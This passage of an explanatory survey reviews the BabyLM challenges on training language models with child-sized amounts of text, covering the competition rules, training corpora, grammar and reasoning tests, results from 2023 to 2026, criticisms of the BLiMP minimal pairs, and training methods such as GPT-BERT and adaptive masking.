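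In-context learning, an ability that large models are known for, did not appear. It means picking up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompting, which takes much less computing, but concluded that the amount of text was too small for robust in-context learning to emerge. In the first round, too, the baseline models had often scored at chance when prompted.

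Charpentier and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022) on induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. In-context learning depends on these heads, which form only after exposure to 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 1.9 to 3.8 billion words. The competition's rules limit training to 1 billion words. The organisers did not measure the threshold in BabyLM models, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the failure.

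### Why more text helps

A learning curve shows how much text it took for an ability to appear under one method of training. It does not by itself show why, partly because more text usually also means more training. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 25,000 to 12.8 million words with 20 passes each, so a text ten times as long brought ten times as many adjustments to the parameters. They call this fixed-recipe scaling and do not treat the curves as the best a model could do with each amount. When they tuned the settings for texts of 100,000 to 1.6 million words, longer training and stronger safeguards against memorising usually worked better. *BLiMP-RO* also used 20 passes and has the same limitation.

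Training repeatedly on the same text can make up for having much less of it. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2020 study in which Raffel and colleagues trained every model on a total of 34 billion tokens but varied how much of that text was distinct. Models with about 500 million tokens of distinct text, which they must have gone through some 68 times, did about as well on practical tasks as models with 34 billion words. This contradicts the finding that such tasks need billions of words, although Raffel and colleagues also used a larger network of a different type.

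The results on MSGS are similar. The winner of the first BabyLM round scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words, while RoBERTa scored 0.24. But the winner went over its text more than 450 times, processing 45 billion words in total. Bazin and colleagues consider even the winner's preference for grammatical rules weak, and report that most entries still favoured surface rules. Even so, a small text evidently does not permanently fix which kind of rule a model prefers.

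What a model learns depends on the content of its text as well as the amount. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained on 100 million tokens with a few targeted additions. The model scored 78.9% on one BLiMP test of reflexive pronouns, in sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticised". Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. Additions targeting one construction often improved performance on related ones too. The additions were aimed at the tests, so the scores are weak evidence of what ordinary text would teach. They do show that a model can fail on a construction it is capable of learning because its text has too few useful examples.

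The same doubt applies to the curves for islands and gaps, which rise late. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the distance between the words that depend on each other and to the rarity of the constructions. Adding text provides both more examples of rare constructions and more training, so a curve can't show whether a rule is hard to learn or just rare in the text. Separating the two requires experiments that add or remove particular kinds of sentence while keeping the total number of words fixed.

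## The BabyLM competitions: rules, tests and scores

Zhang and colleagues' twelve models all share RoBERTa's design, so their learning curves show how much that design learns from a given amount of text. Another design might learn more. BabyLM fixes the amount of text, and each team tries to find the best way to use it.

The competition has run every year since 2023. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, who organised the first round, wanted models similar enough to human learners to be useful in psychology, a cheap way to test training methods, and research that a university could afford. The first winning method did little to advance these aims because it went over the same text hundreds of times. The organisers have since changed the rules.

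### Limits on text and repetition

Every round has had a Strict track, with at most 100 million words of training text, and a Strict-Small track, with at most 10 million. In 2023, teams on both tracks had to use text that the organisers supplied. A third track, Loose, had the same limit as Strict but allowed unlimited material other than language, such as images or music. Its word limit included any text used to train helper programs, such as hand-annotated sentences for a parser. Later rounds dropped the Loose track and let teams compile their own text within the limits.

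In the first two rounds, a model could read its text any number of times. The 2023 Strict-Small winner read its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, for a total of over 20 billion words. In 2024 the organisers again found that more passes brought higher scores. Charpentier and colleagues argued for a limit because no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times, and because unlimited passes favour groups with more computers. Since 2025 a Strict-Small model may read at most 100 million words counting repeats, and models in the other tracks at most 1 billion. A model trained on its full allowance of text can read it ten times.

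This cap is still generous, since the average child in the Denver recordings would take 21 years to hear 100 million words. It also applies only to the model a team submits. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that richer groups can still try more settings before the final run. They chose not to limit computation, partly because operations are harder to count than words. They also think the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child has available.

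### The training text

The organisers provide about as much text as a child hears, but only part of it is speech to children. The table gives the Strict track's text for the first round and for 2025, in millions of words.

| Source | Kind of text | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Conversations with young children | 4.2 | 29 |
| British National Corpus | Dialogue | 8.2 | 8 |
| Switchboard | Dialogue | 1.2 | 1 |
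| OpenSubtitles | Film subtitles | 31.3 | 20 |
| QED | Subtitles of educational videos | 10.2 | none |
| Project Gutenberg | Books (children's stories in 2025) | 9.5 | 26 |
| Two other collections | Children's books | 8.8 | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Encyclopedia in simple English | 14.7 | 15 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | 10.1 | none |
| Total | | 98 | about 100 |

The organisers estimated that 56% of the 2023 text was transcribed or scripted speech and that about 40% was written for children or suitable for them. By the same measure, a little under 60% of the 2025 text is speech and about 70% is suitable for children. Most of the increase in text suitable for children comes from CHILDES and children's stories. The 2025 text has 29 million words from CHILDES, although in 2023 the organisers had estimated the total amount of transcribed speech to children at under 10 million words.

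The Strict-Small text of 2023 was a random tenth of the Strict text. Only 440,000 of its 10 million words were speech to children, fewer than came from the full Wikipedia. A model trained on it therefore got much more formal writing than a toddler does, and much less of the simple, repetitive talk.

The text also contained material unfit for children. Choshen and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Trhlik and colleagues, who found racist and sexualised passages in the text and rated it more toxic than the text used to train larger models such as BERT. The organisers released a cleaned version for the 2026 round.

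### The tests

Entrants can use any model design that assigns probabilities to strings of text, because most of the tests compare the probabilities of two or more strings. The table lists the 2026 English tests, based on the descriptions in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) and in Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
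|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the acceptable sentence in a minimal pair | 50 |
| BLiMP supplement | Do the same for questions, dialogue and word categories | 50 |
| EWoK | Prefer the sentence that fits the situation described | 50 |
| COMPS | Prefer the sentence that gives a newly named thing the properties of its category | 50 |
| Entity tracking | Choose the contents of a box, from five options, after objects have been moved | 20 |
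| Global PIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday physical task | 37.5 |
| GLUE tasks | Answer questions about sentences and passages after fine-tuning | Depends on the task |
| Reading times | Give higher surprisal to words that people read slowly | About 0 |
| Word learning | Learn words in the order that children do | About 0 |

EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) tests whether a model's preference between two sentences changes with the situation. In an invented example, a model should prefer "The cup is above the book" to "The cup is below the book" after "Ann put the cup on the book", and the reverse after "Ann put the book on the cup". The BLiMP supplement includes the yes/no questions at the centre of the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, which BLiMP leaves out. It also tests whether a model prefers an answer that names a person or an animal after a "who" question, and a reply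 that contains "you" after a question that begins "Can I".

The GLUE tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. Because small models cannot learn such tasks from a prompt, teams fine-tune them on labelled examples, up to 10,000 per task since 2025. The organisers allow this text beyond the word limit because the examples for one task add little to a model's general command of the language.

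The reading-time test starts from how much of the variation in people's reading times is explained by factors such as word length and frequency. Call this share R₀², and the share explained once the model's surprisal is added R₁². The 2026 score is

q = (R₁² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²)

If surprisal raises the share from 20% to 24%, the score is 0.04/0.80, or 5 out of 100. A score of 5 is therefore better than it looks beside a BLiMP score of 70, since guessing scores 50 on BLiMP.

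In most rounds the organisers keep some tests secret until shortly before the deadline, so teams cannot tune their models to them. The hidden tests of 2023 included the BLiMP supplement and MSGS, which measures whether a model prefers grammatical or surface rules. The hidden tests included COMPS in 2025 and Global PIQA in 2026.

The overall scoring has also changed. In 2023, BLiMP and its supplement counted for half, the GLUE tasks for 30% and MSGS for 20%. The 2025 round had one prize for the language tests and another for human-likeness, which covers measures such as reading times and word learning. The 2026 score is the plain average of the nine tests in the table. Overall scores from different years therefore cannot be compared.

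### Results from 2023 to 2025

The first round drew 31 teams and 162 models, of which 118 were in Strict-Small. ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel, won both Strict and Strict-Small with a modified version of BERT. The organisers trained simple baseline models on the same text. They also tested two models trained on far more text, RoBERTa and Meta's Llama 2 70B, the second of which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

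| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 63 | 53 | 62 | 10 | 50 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 | 67 | 74 | 29 | 66 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 75 | 68 | 70 | 13 | 60 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 | 77 | 78 | 47 | 74 |
| RoBERTa | 30 billion words | 87 | 76 | 79 | 24 | 70 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.5 trillion words | 84 | 75 | 84 | 26 | 71 |

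The organisers reported that the winner, ELC-BERT, had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. This is true of the overall score, but its lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from MSGS. ELC-BERT leads by 3 points overall, and its advantage on MSGS contributes about 4. On the other tests combined the two models are about level, with Llama 2 well ahead on GLUE. The conditions also favoured small models, because the organisers removed every test item containing a word that occurs fewer than twice in the Strict-Small text.

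Still, on BLiMP, ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the organisers' best baseline did with 100 million. Zhang and colleagues' RoBERTa models, which were tuned with some care, had scored 72 with 10 million words and 78 with 100 million, although on the full test. Better training can evidently replace much of the extra text that models had seemed to need.

Steuer and colleagues won a prize in 2023 for showing that a model's scores on the competition's tests did not correlate with how well it predicted human psycholinguistic data, such as reading behaviour.

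The second round, in 2024, drew 31 papers and 64 models. It replaced the Loose track with one for text and pictures. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports that the best model was GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81.2% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86.1% with 100 million, only a point better than ELC-BERT at either size. Models scored close to chance on EWoK, a test the organisers added that year.

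GPT-BERT scored 2.5 points below individual people, who scored 88.6%, and more than 10 points below the majority choice of 20 people, which scored 96.4%. Warstadt and colleagues, who built BLiMP, calculated both human scores from the same 6,700 judgments. Twenty Americans recruited online each judged five pairs from each of the 67 sets, choosing between two sentences as the models do.

A majority vote cancels out most of the slips that tired or hurried people make. A trained model gives the same answer every time, so its errors are not such slips. The majority figure is therefore a better estimate of what English speakers know, while the individual figure is a better estimate of how they perform on a dull task. The organisers used the individual figure in 2023 when they wrote that the best model was only about 3% short of human performance. But the majority figure rests on just 335 pairs,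 and the team had left out two sets of pairs on which the majority too often disagreed with the intended answers. All the judges were adults, so neither figure shows how a five-year-old would do.

The 2025 round was smaller, with 32 models from 15 teams. It was the first with the cap on exposure and a prize for human-likeness. It also had an interaction track, in which a model could get feedback from a larger one. The organisers used GPT-BERT as the main baseline for the text tracks and retrained it with ten passes, so it had no advantage from extra repetition. The table gives the best scores in each track for new models and for baselines. The new models were competing for prizes, except the one in the pictures track, which came from a workshop paper.

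| Track | Language tests: entries | Language tests: baselines | Human-likeness: entries | Human-likeness: baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Pictures | 49.0 | 55.8 | −9.3 | 7.6 |

The previous year's winner beat every new entry in Strict, but only four teams entered that track, so this is weak evidence that methods have stopped improving. Entries beat the baselines in Strict-Small and Interaction, but by small margins on the language tests. The organisers trained three versions of GPT-BERT and scored each in two ways. The six results in Strict-Small ranged from 54.0 to 57.3, a spread larger than the winner's lead of 1.0.

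The lead on human-likeness in Strict-Small is much larger, but Charpentier and colleagues note that the winner, MoEP, did particularly well on the word-learning test, so that test may account for much of the lead. AMLM-Hard-Decay, the masked model that won on language tests, scored only 8.4 on human-likeness. A close variant scored 58.0 on language and 26.7 on human-likeness. Since such similar models differed by 18 points on human-likeness, the score is probably not a stable property of a training method.

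Some models in the Strict and Interaction tracks matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all scored below both Llama and people on the GLUE tasks. Askari and colleagues' award-winning study of conversational norms, also from this round, made a rare comparison with children. It found that models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but much worse than children.

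### The 2026 round and other languages

The fourth round added a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The organisers also closed the picture and interaction tracks, which had attracted few entries and none that beat the best Strict models or the baselines. Teams may still use pictures or feedback in Strict and Strict-Small. The workshop took place in Budapest in October 2026. The scores below come from participants' papers and public leaderboards rather than from the final awards.

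On 8 September, the highest overall score on the public Strict-Small leaderboard was 42.25, achieved by a model from Qiushi Engine. This AI system at Zhejiang University reviewed the literature, designed the methods and ran the experiments autonomously. An earlier model from the same system scored 42.02, and the eight best models from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues report that these ten models scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, well below the 81.2% GPT-BERT got in 2024 with the same amount of text. The cap on exposure probably explains part of the drop, since GPT-BERT had no such limit. These were also the ten with the best averages over nine tests, so other models may have done better on grammar. On entity tracking the ten models scored 17% to 29%, where guessing gives 20%, and on Global PIQA they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. Ten million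 words were enough for these models to learn a fair amount of grammar, but they could barely keep track of where things were or work out how to do everyday tasks.

Small differences in human-likeness strongly affect the ranking. BabySteps had the best average on the seven language tests but came eighth of the ten models because it scored −3.72 on human-likeness, against 4.10 for the leader. That gap accounts for 1.7 points of the overall score, more than the difference between first and tenth place. Part of the problem is the word-learning test, where a model scores zero unless its correlation with children's learning order passes a statistical threshold, so a slight change in a model can move its score abruptly. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK, entity tracking and the BLiMP supplement as secondary evidence because they also appear noisy.

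The multilingual track takes its text from *BabyBabelLM* (2026), a collection for 45 languages that aims to give each the equivalent of 100 million English words. Word counts can't be compared fairly across languages, because Chinese is written without spaces between words and some languages express more per word than others. The organisers therefore compare how many bytes each language needs to say the same thing. By their estimate, 100 megabytes of English correspond to about 105 of Dutch and 99 of Chinese. Teams divide a total of 100 million words, adjusted in this way, among English, Dutch and Chinese as they like. Because Dutch is close to English in ancestry and script and Chinese is not, the organisers can see how far learning one language helps with another.

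Grammar tests cover much less in most languages than in English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages, but all of them test agreement, such as whether a verb matches its subject in number. A model could do well on it without learning anything about questions or islands. Agreement is also more common in Indo-European languages, which are over-represented in the test, and Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects.

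A model trained on one language can use the whole word limit for that language. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a model trained only on French, within the 100-million-word limit, that scored 86.0% on minimal pairs in Quebec French. The best English BLiMP score on the competition's leaderboard in early May was 80.75%. The two tests contain different pairs, so the French model is not necessarily better at grammar, but the result suggests that such scores are not limited to English.

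A separate contest for Chinese, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), drew 18 teams. Its organisers scored models on language understanding, cognitive modelling and knowledge of Chinese characters, and averaged the three. BabyDragon-v4 came first overall and on characters. Two other teams won understanding and cognitive modelling, and the English rounds also had different winners for language tests and resemblance to people. The team in fifth place scored 59 on understanding, 33 on cognitive modelling and 59 on characters, and the team in thirteenth place scored 53, 30 and 50.

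### Doubts about minimal pairs

BLiMP has been in every round, and the strongest claims about small models depend on it. Its sentence pairs come from templates, so the thousand pairs in each set have nearly the same structure. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues asked what a learner would need to know to pass them.

Six of BLiMP's 67 sets test whether a verb agrees with its subject. In four of these, the subject is right next to the verb, so a program that knows only which two words tend to occur together could pass. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. A model could pass by learning the wrong rule, that the verb agrees with the first noun. The pairs on reflexives, such as "Many girls insulted themselves", have only one noun before the pronoun, so the model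 never has to choose between nouns. The team considers about half of the sets uninformative for reasons like these.

They then trained two very simple programs on about 5 million tokens of speech to children. One counted sequences of up to five words, and the other counted sequences of up to five parts of speech. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small masked model that Huebner and colleagues had trained on the same text. At least one of the programs beat BabyBERTa on about a third of BLiMP's sets and on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro, a similar test that Huebner and colleagues wrote using simpler words.

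This shows that many of the sets are weak, but it doesn't show that BabyBERTa learned no more than the programs did. On average BabyBERTa got 79% of Zorro right, while the word program got 63% and the part-of-speech program 58%. The team also reports a combined score of 83% for the two programs, but that score counts a pair as correct if either program gets it right, so two programs guessing at random would score 75%.

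The best BabyLM entries are also much stronger than BabyBERTa. GPT-BERT cannot have reached 86% on BLiMP with local word patterns alone, since a model that counts five-word sequences scores only 61%, even when trained on billions of words. It could still have used rules like "agree with the first noun", which work over any distance and can give the right answer without following the actual grammatical rule.

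Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues said they were sympathetic to doubts about BLiMP, but defended it because linguists also use minimal pairs to study grammar. They believe the near-human scores reflect real grammatical generalisations. Their defence supports the use of minimal pairs better than it supports the templates BLiMP uses to generate them. Linguists usually choose a pair because two rival rules give different answers for it, but in many of BLiMP's sets the correct rule and a cruder one give the same answer.

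Ungrammatical sentences are rare in ordinary text, but templates let researchers produce thousands that each differ from a grammatical sentence in exactly one way. Templates also produce odd sentences. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that making both sentences in a pair equally odd is enough to solve this, because oddness may interact with grammar. They cite work by Sprouse and colleagues in which implausible meanings affected people's judgments. They recommend using sentences from linguistics textbooks and journals that large groups of people have already rated. On one such collection, the models they tested judged sentences differently from people.

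Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence without a second one for comparison. This objection is weaker for BabyLM because the human scores on BLiMP also come from choosing between two sentences. But the test does not show that a model can notice, as people can, that something is wrong with a single strange sentence.

Hu and colleagues' defence of string probability requires both sentences in a pair to express the same message, and some of BLiMP's pairs meet this condition better than others. "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" meet it. "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" meet it less well, because the faulty sentence has a different verb and is presumably a failed attempt to say something else. BLiMP marks a model correct whether it gives the first sentence a higher probability because it has learned that "boast"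 cannot take a direct object or because "disturbing" is the more likely word after "Rose wasn't".

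## Training methods that get more out of a fixed amount of text

A winning BabyLM entry usually differs from the organisers' baselines in several ways, so its lead does not show which change helped. A better guide is the gain over a matching baseline, the nearest model without the change. By that measure, most of the methods below add about a point or less to a BLiMP score. According to Charpentier and colleagues, the best entries in 2025, as in earlier rounds, changed the model's design or what it learns to predict, although the most popular approach was arranging the text in a helpful order.

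### Weighting the earlier layers

In a standard transformer, the input to each layer is the plain sum of the outputs of all the layers before it. The initial lists of numbers for the tokens count as layer 0. In ELC-BERT, which won the first BabyLM round, Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, replaced the sum with a weighted average:

inputₙ = α₀ · output₀ + α₁ · output₁ + … + αₙ₋₁ · outputₙ₋₁

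Each layer has its own weights on the layers below it. These add up to 1, and training adjusts them along with the other parameters. In the version for 100 million words, each layer starts with the most weight on the one just below it. Layer 3, for example, starts with weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58 on layers 0, 1 and 2. In one variant, the first five layers ended up with heavy weight on layer 0, while layers 6 to 10 had almost none on layers 0 to 3.

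With 100 million words, the winning model, ELC-BERT, scored 10 points higher on BLiMP, a test of grammar, than the organisers' RoBERTa baseline. But LTG-BERT, the model that ELC-BERT modifies, scored half a point higher than ELC-BERT, so most of ELC-BERT's lead over the baseline came from LTG-BERT's design and from hundreds of passes over the text. LTG-BERT is built for small texts. It hides runs of adjacent tokens as well as single ones, and its attention handles a token's position separately from its identity.

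The layer weights helped more on MSGS, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical rules to surface rules. In Charpentier and Samuel's own runs, the score rose from −0.42 to −0.26, so the model still leaned towards surface rules. The runs varied widely, and the same entry scored 0.47 in the competition. When Charpentier and Samuel removed the weights from their next model, its BLiMP score fell by 1.3 points, but two other scores rose slightly and training ran up to a third faster. They concluded that the value of the weights was unclear.

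### Training one network on both objectives

The next model was GPT-BERT, the best of the 2024 round. In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) wanted one network that could work as both a causal and a masked model. This is difficult because the two kinds of model predict the same token at different positions. A causal model predicts the next token, so it predicts token 3 at position 2, while a masked model predicts token 3 at position 3, where the blank is.

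GPT-BERT moves the masked model's guess back by one position, so that the output at position 2 is always about token 3. With "The cats annoy Tim", the two modes then work like this:

| | Causal mode | Masked mode |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The cats annoy Tim | The cats ___ Tim |
| Tokens the network can use at "cats" | The, cats | The, cats, the blank, Tim |
| Correct prediction at "cats" | annoy | annoy |

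The same network handles both causal and masked training with no extra parts. Only the input and the tokens that attention can reach change. The team made two copies of the training text, one for each objective, and tried different mixtures. Replacing one sixteenth of a causal model's training with masked training raised its BLiMP score by 4.2 points when the scoring used the words on both sides of each position. This comparison favors the mixture, because a purely causal model was never trained to use later words. The final version used fifteen parts masked training to one part causal.

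GPT-BERT's gains over LTG-BERT are small on BLiMP and larger on the GLUE tasks, but GPT-BERT was also trained on different text. A third came from the BabyLM collection, a third from educational web pages, and a third from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages written by a language model. When trained on the BabyLM text alone, the 10-million-word model scored only 0.2 points lower on BLiMP, but 2.0 points lower on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. The model trained on the mixture had led ELC-BERT by 3.6 points on EWoK, so more than half of that lead came from the choice of text.

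The mixture also produced weak in-context learning. With twenty labelled film reviews in the prompt, hybrid models trained on 100 million words scored 0.5 to 5.7 points higher than they would have by always giving the more common answer. Models trained on only one objective scored below that baseline. The hybrid models' gains fall short of the robust in-context learning that the 2025 organisers found missing.

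### Choosing which tokens to hide

A standard masked model hides 15% of the tokens on each pass and learns only from predicting those. Over the ten passes that BabyLM has allowed since 2025, it therefore predicts each token 1.5 times on average, while a causal model predicts each one ten times. One way to make up for this is to choose more carefully which tokens to hide.

The winner of the 2025 Strict-Small prize for language tests, by Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, hides a token more often if the model predicts it badly:

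1. The training program starts with the same chance, say 15%, of hiding any token.
2. Over 200 batches of text, it counts how often the model predicts each hidden token correctly. The token's score is (correct + 0.5) / (total + 1).
3. It multiplies 15% by one minus the score, and averages the result with the old chance, giving the new figure a weight of 0.8.
4. It rescales the chances within each stretch of text so that the average stays at 15%, and then repeats the process.

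Suppose the model guesses one token correctly 90% of the time and always gets another wrong. Before rescaling, the first token's chance of being hidden falls to about 4%, while the second's stays at about 15%, so the program hides the second three and a half times as often. It hid many adverbs, verbs and numbers, but few particles such as "to", which are easy to guess when the next word is visible. The winning version also lowered the overall share of tokens hidden from 40% to 15% during training.

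Averaged over three runs, this beat ordinary masking by 0.5 points on BLiMP and 0.7 on the GLUE tasks. Edman and Fraser gained much more by removing the speech to children from the training text and adding artificially generated sentences, each with a paraphrase and a contradiction. With ordinary masking and the same vocabulary size, this raised the BLiMP score by 4.3 points and the GLUE average by 3.4. Several GLUE tasks test whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing or if one follows from the other, so the added text resembled those tasks.

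Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training*, varied the proportion of hidden tokens instead. Their method adapts diffusion, which trains image generators to remove noise from pictures at every level from slight to total. The text version hides tokens rather than adding noise. For each stretch of text, the training program picks a new proportion to hide, anywhere from none to all, and the model fills in the blanks. The trained model can also write by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in step by step.

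The best schedule hid 36% of tokens on average, more than twice the standard rate, which gave the model more predictions to learn from on each pass. With it, the model scored 79.1% on BLiMP, compared with 77.9% under a schedule that chose all proportions equally often and hid half the tokens on average. The team also tried hiding rare words more often, which left BLiMP scores unchanged and raised scores on the BLiMP supplement by 1 point, about the size of the variation between runs. The setting was so mild that a large effect was unlikely. By my calculation, a token near the common end of the frequency ranking was typically still hidden about 90% as often as the rarest one.

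In the 2025 Strict track, the diffusion entry scored 3 points higher than the organisers' GPT-2 on the language tests, but 4.6 points lower than their best GPT-BERT.

### Experts and teachers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks (experts) and a router that sends each token to only some of them. The model can then have many parameters but use few for each token, and different experts can specialise. Tapaninaho's MoEP, which won the 2025 Strict-Small prize for human-likeness, uses this design. It beat the organisers' GPT-2 by 4 points on language tests and 12 on human-likeness, but Charpentier and colleagues' best GPT-BERT beat it by 4 points on the language tests.

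A failed training run in Edman and Fraser's experiments suggests caution about the human-likeness figure, which depended heavily on the word-learning test. They trained one model with badly chosen settings, and its error shot up and never recovered. This broken model scored 34.2 on word learning, compared with −0.9 for their working submission, and its average over all the tests was higher than that of any working model in the study. It did badly on BLiMP and the GLUE tasks, as a broken model should. They conclude that those two tests are trustworthy but that most of the others need a good deal of caution.

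Distillation trains a model, the student, to imitate the predictions of other models, its teachers. In ordinary training, only the word that comes next in the text counts as correct. If the text continues "The child drank the" with "milk", then "juice" and "chair" are treated as equally wrong. A teacher gives some probability to "juice" and almost none to "chair", so the student gets more information from each position. If the teachers trained on the same small text as the student, the method needs no extra text.

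Timiryasov and Tastet used distillation in 2023 to train Baby Llama, whose teachers had all learned from the 10-million-word BabyLM text. They reported that the student beat its teachers and also a similar model trained without them. It came fourth in the Strict-Small track with 60 points overall, about 10 more than the best baseline. In the 2025 interaction track, teams could use a larger model as a teacher but could not show the student the teacher's probabilities.

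### New methods in 2026

Large networks tend to memorise short texts, but shrinking a network also reduces the computation it does on each token. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* separates size from computation by sending each token through the same block of layers 16 or 24 times, instead of through twelve layers with their own parameters. Only a few small adjustment parameters differ between rounds.

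The design also shrinks the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. These tables take up 25 million parameters in a standard 41-million-parameter model. Storing fewer numbers for each token and expanding them with a shared set of weights halved the tables' size. This alone accounted for more than half of the recursive model's total gain on BLiMP at 10 million words.

Several 2026 entries changed what goes into the network. Normally a separate program, the tokeniser, fixes how words split into tokens before training begins. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* lets the split change during training. The word "dogs" can stay whole or split in seven ways, such as "dog" + "s" or "d" + "ogs". The model adds up the probabilities of all the permitted splits, so training favours the splits that make the text easier to predict. The resulting pieces only partly match the meaningful parts of words. For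 example, the causal version split "playing" into "playi" + "ng", while the masked version split it into "play" + "ing".

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained models on non-language sequences before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. The sequences came from artificial grammars, piano music, proteins, random numbers, and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules. Music, the grammars and the simpler automata gave the largest head start in predicting text. The best of these models reached the baseline's final error with only about 60% as many tokens, even counting the non-language sequences.

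The head start did not carry over to the language tests. The best artificial data, from the simpler automata, raised the average on tests without fine-tuning by 0.4 points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.1), while training first on English Wikipedia raised it by 1.2 points (0.6 to 1.9). Even on tests of syntax, where the team expected artificial grammars to help most, no kind of artificial data raised scores by more than 2 points. Since random numbers also reduced the prediction error slightly, some of the benefit may come from better starting values for the parameters.

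Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe the automated research system behind the leading Strict-Small entry of September 2026. The system rewrote passages more compactly and used the words this saved for new material. It then hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so that the model had to use information from further back, while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary text stable. This last stage added 0.23 points to the overall score.

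The table gives gains over matching baselines in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Change | Baseline | Words | BLiMP | GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer weights (ELC-BERT) | LTG-BERT | 10 million | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| | | 100 million | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Both objectives and new text (GPT-BERT) | LTG-BERT | 10 million | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| | | 100 million | +0.3 | +3.6 |
| Hiding hard tokens | Same model, ordinary masking | 10 million | +0.5 | +0.7 |
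| Reusing one block | Best standard transformer | 10 million | +0.9 | not given |
| | | 100 million | +1.0 | not given |
| Learned splitting, causal | GPT-2 | 10 million | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| | | 100 million | +3.5 | −0.6 |
| Learned splitting, masked | DeBERTa | 10 million | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| | | 100 million | +4.3 | −0.6 |

Learned splitting produced the largest gains on BLiMP, but from weaker baselines. With 10 million words, the causal model scored 68.8%, still below the 71.7% that the organisers' GPT-BERT scored under the same rules.

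### Why masked models do well on grammar tests

Masked models won the first round, and GPT-BERT scored highest when used as a masked model, partly because of how sentences are scored. In "The cats annoys Tim", the error can lower a causal model's probabilities only at "annoys" or later. A masked model also scores "cats" with "annoys" in view and gives it a low probability, so one mistake lowers the scores of two words. Charpentier and Samuel found that every version of their network with some masked training did best on BLiMP when it could use the words on both sides of the one it was predicting.

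Another reason is probably the number of passes over the text. A masked model gets different blanks on each pass, whereas a causal model makes the same predictions again and can start to memorise them. When the 2025 rules limited training to ten passes, the masked models' lead on BLiMP disappeared. With 10 million words, the organisers' mostly causal GPT-BERT scored 71.7% and the mostly masked one 70.4%. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, the causal GPT-2 likewise beat the masked DeBERTa by about a point with both 10 million and 100 million words, though DeBERTa did better on the GLUE tasks with 100 million.

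Bazin and colleagues doubt that masked models are good stand-ins for a child, because a child must learn to speak as well as understand. The models also differ from human listeners, who have to make sense of a sentence before it ends. The score a masked model gives a sentence is not the sentence's probability, so it can be used to rank two sentences but doesn't describe how anyone could produce one.

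The 2025 baselines show this conflict. Charpentier and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-BERT on each of the two text sizes and scored all six models twice, once using the words on both sides and once from left to right. Using both sides gave a higher average on language tests for all six, but scoring from left to right gave higher human-likeness for five, which makes sense because that measure includes reading times. Choosing the model with the best grammar score may therefore mean choosing one that behaves less like a person.

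GPT-BERT can at least produce text one word at a time. Its 2024 samples were grammatical but repetitive, and when the team penalised repetition, the model made factual errors, placing the Maya in Brazil and the Peruvian city of Cusco in Guatemala. It did best in left-to-right mode when trained on a more even mixture of the two objectives, such as equal parts. That version would be a better model of a child than the winning version, although its scores are lower.

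### What extra computation adds

In 2024, entries that used more computation generally scored higher. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found this relationship only in the interaction track, not in Strict or Strict-Small. The likely reason is the new cap on passes through the text, since repeating the text had been the easiest way to use more computation. But Strict and Strict-Small had only 22 new models between them, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

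*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* tests the effect by experiment, ignoring the cap where necessary. There are three ways to spend more computation on a fixed text:

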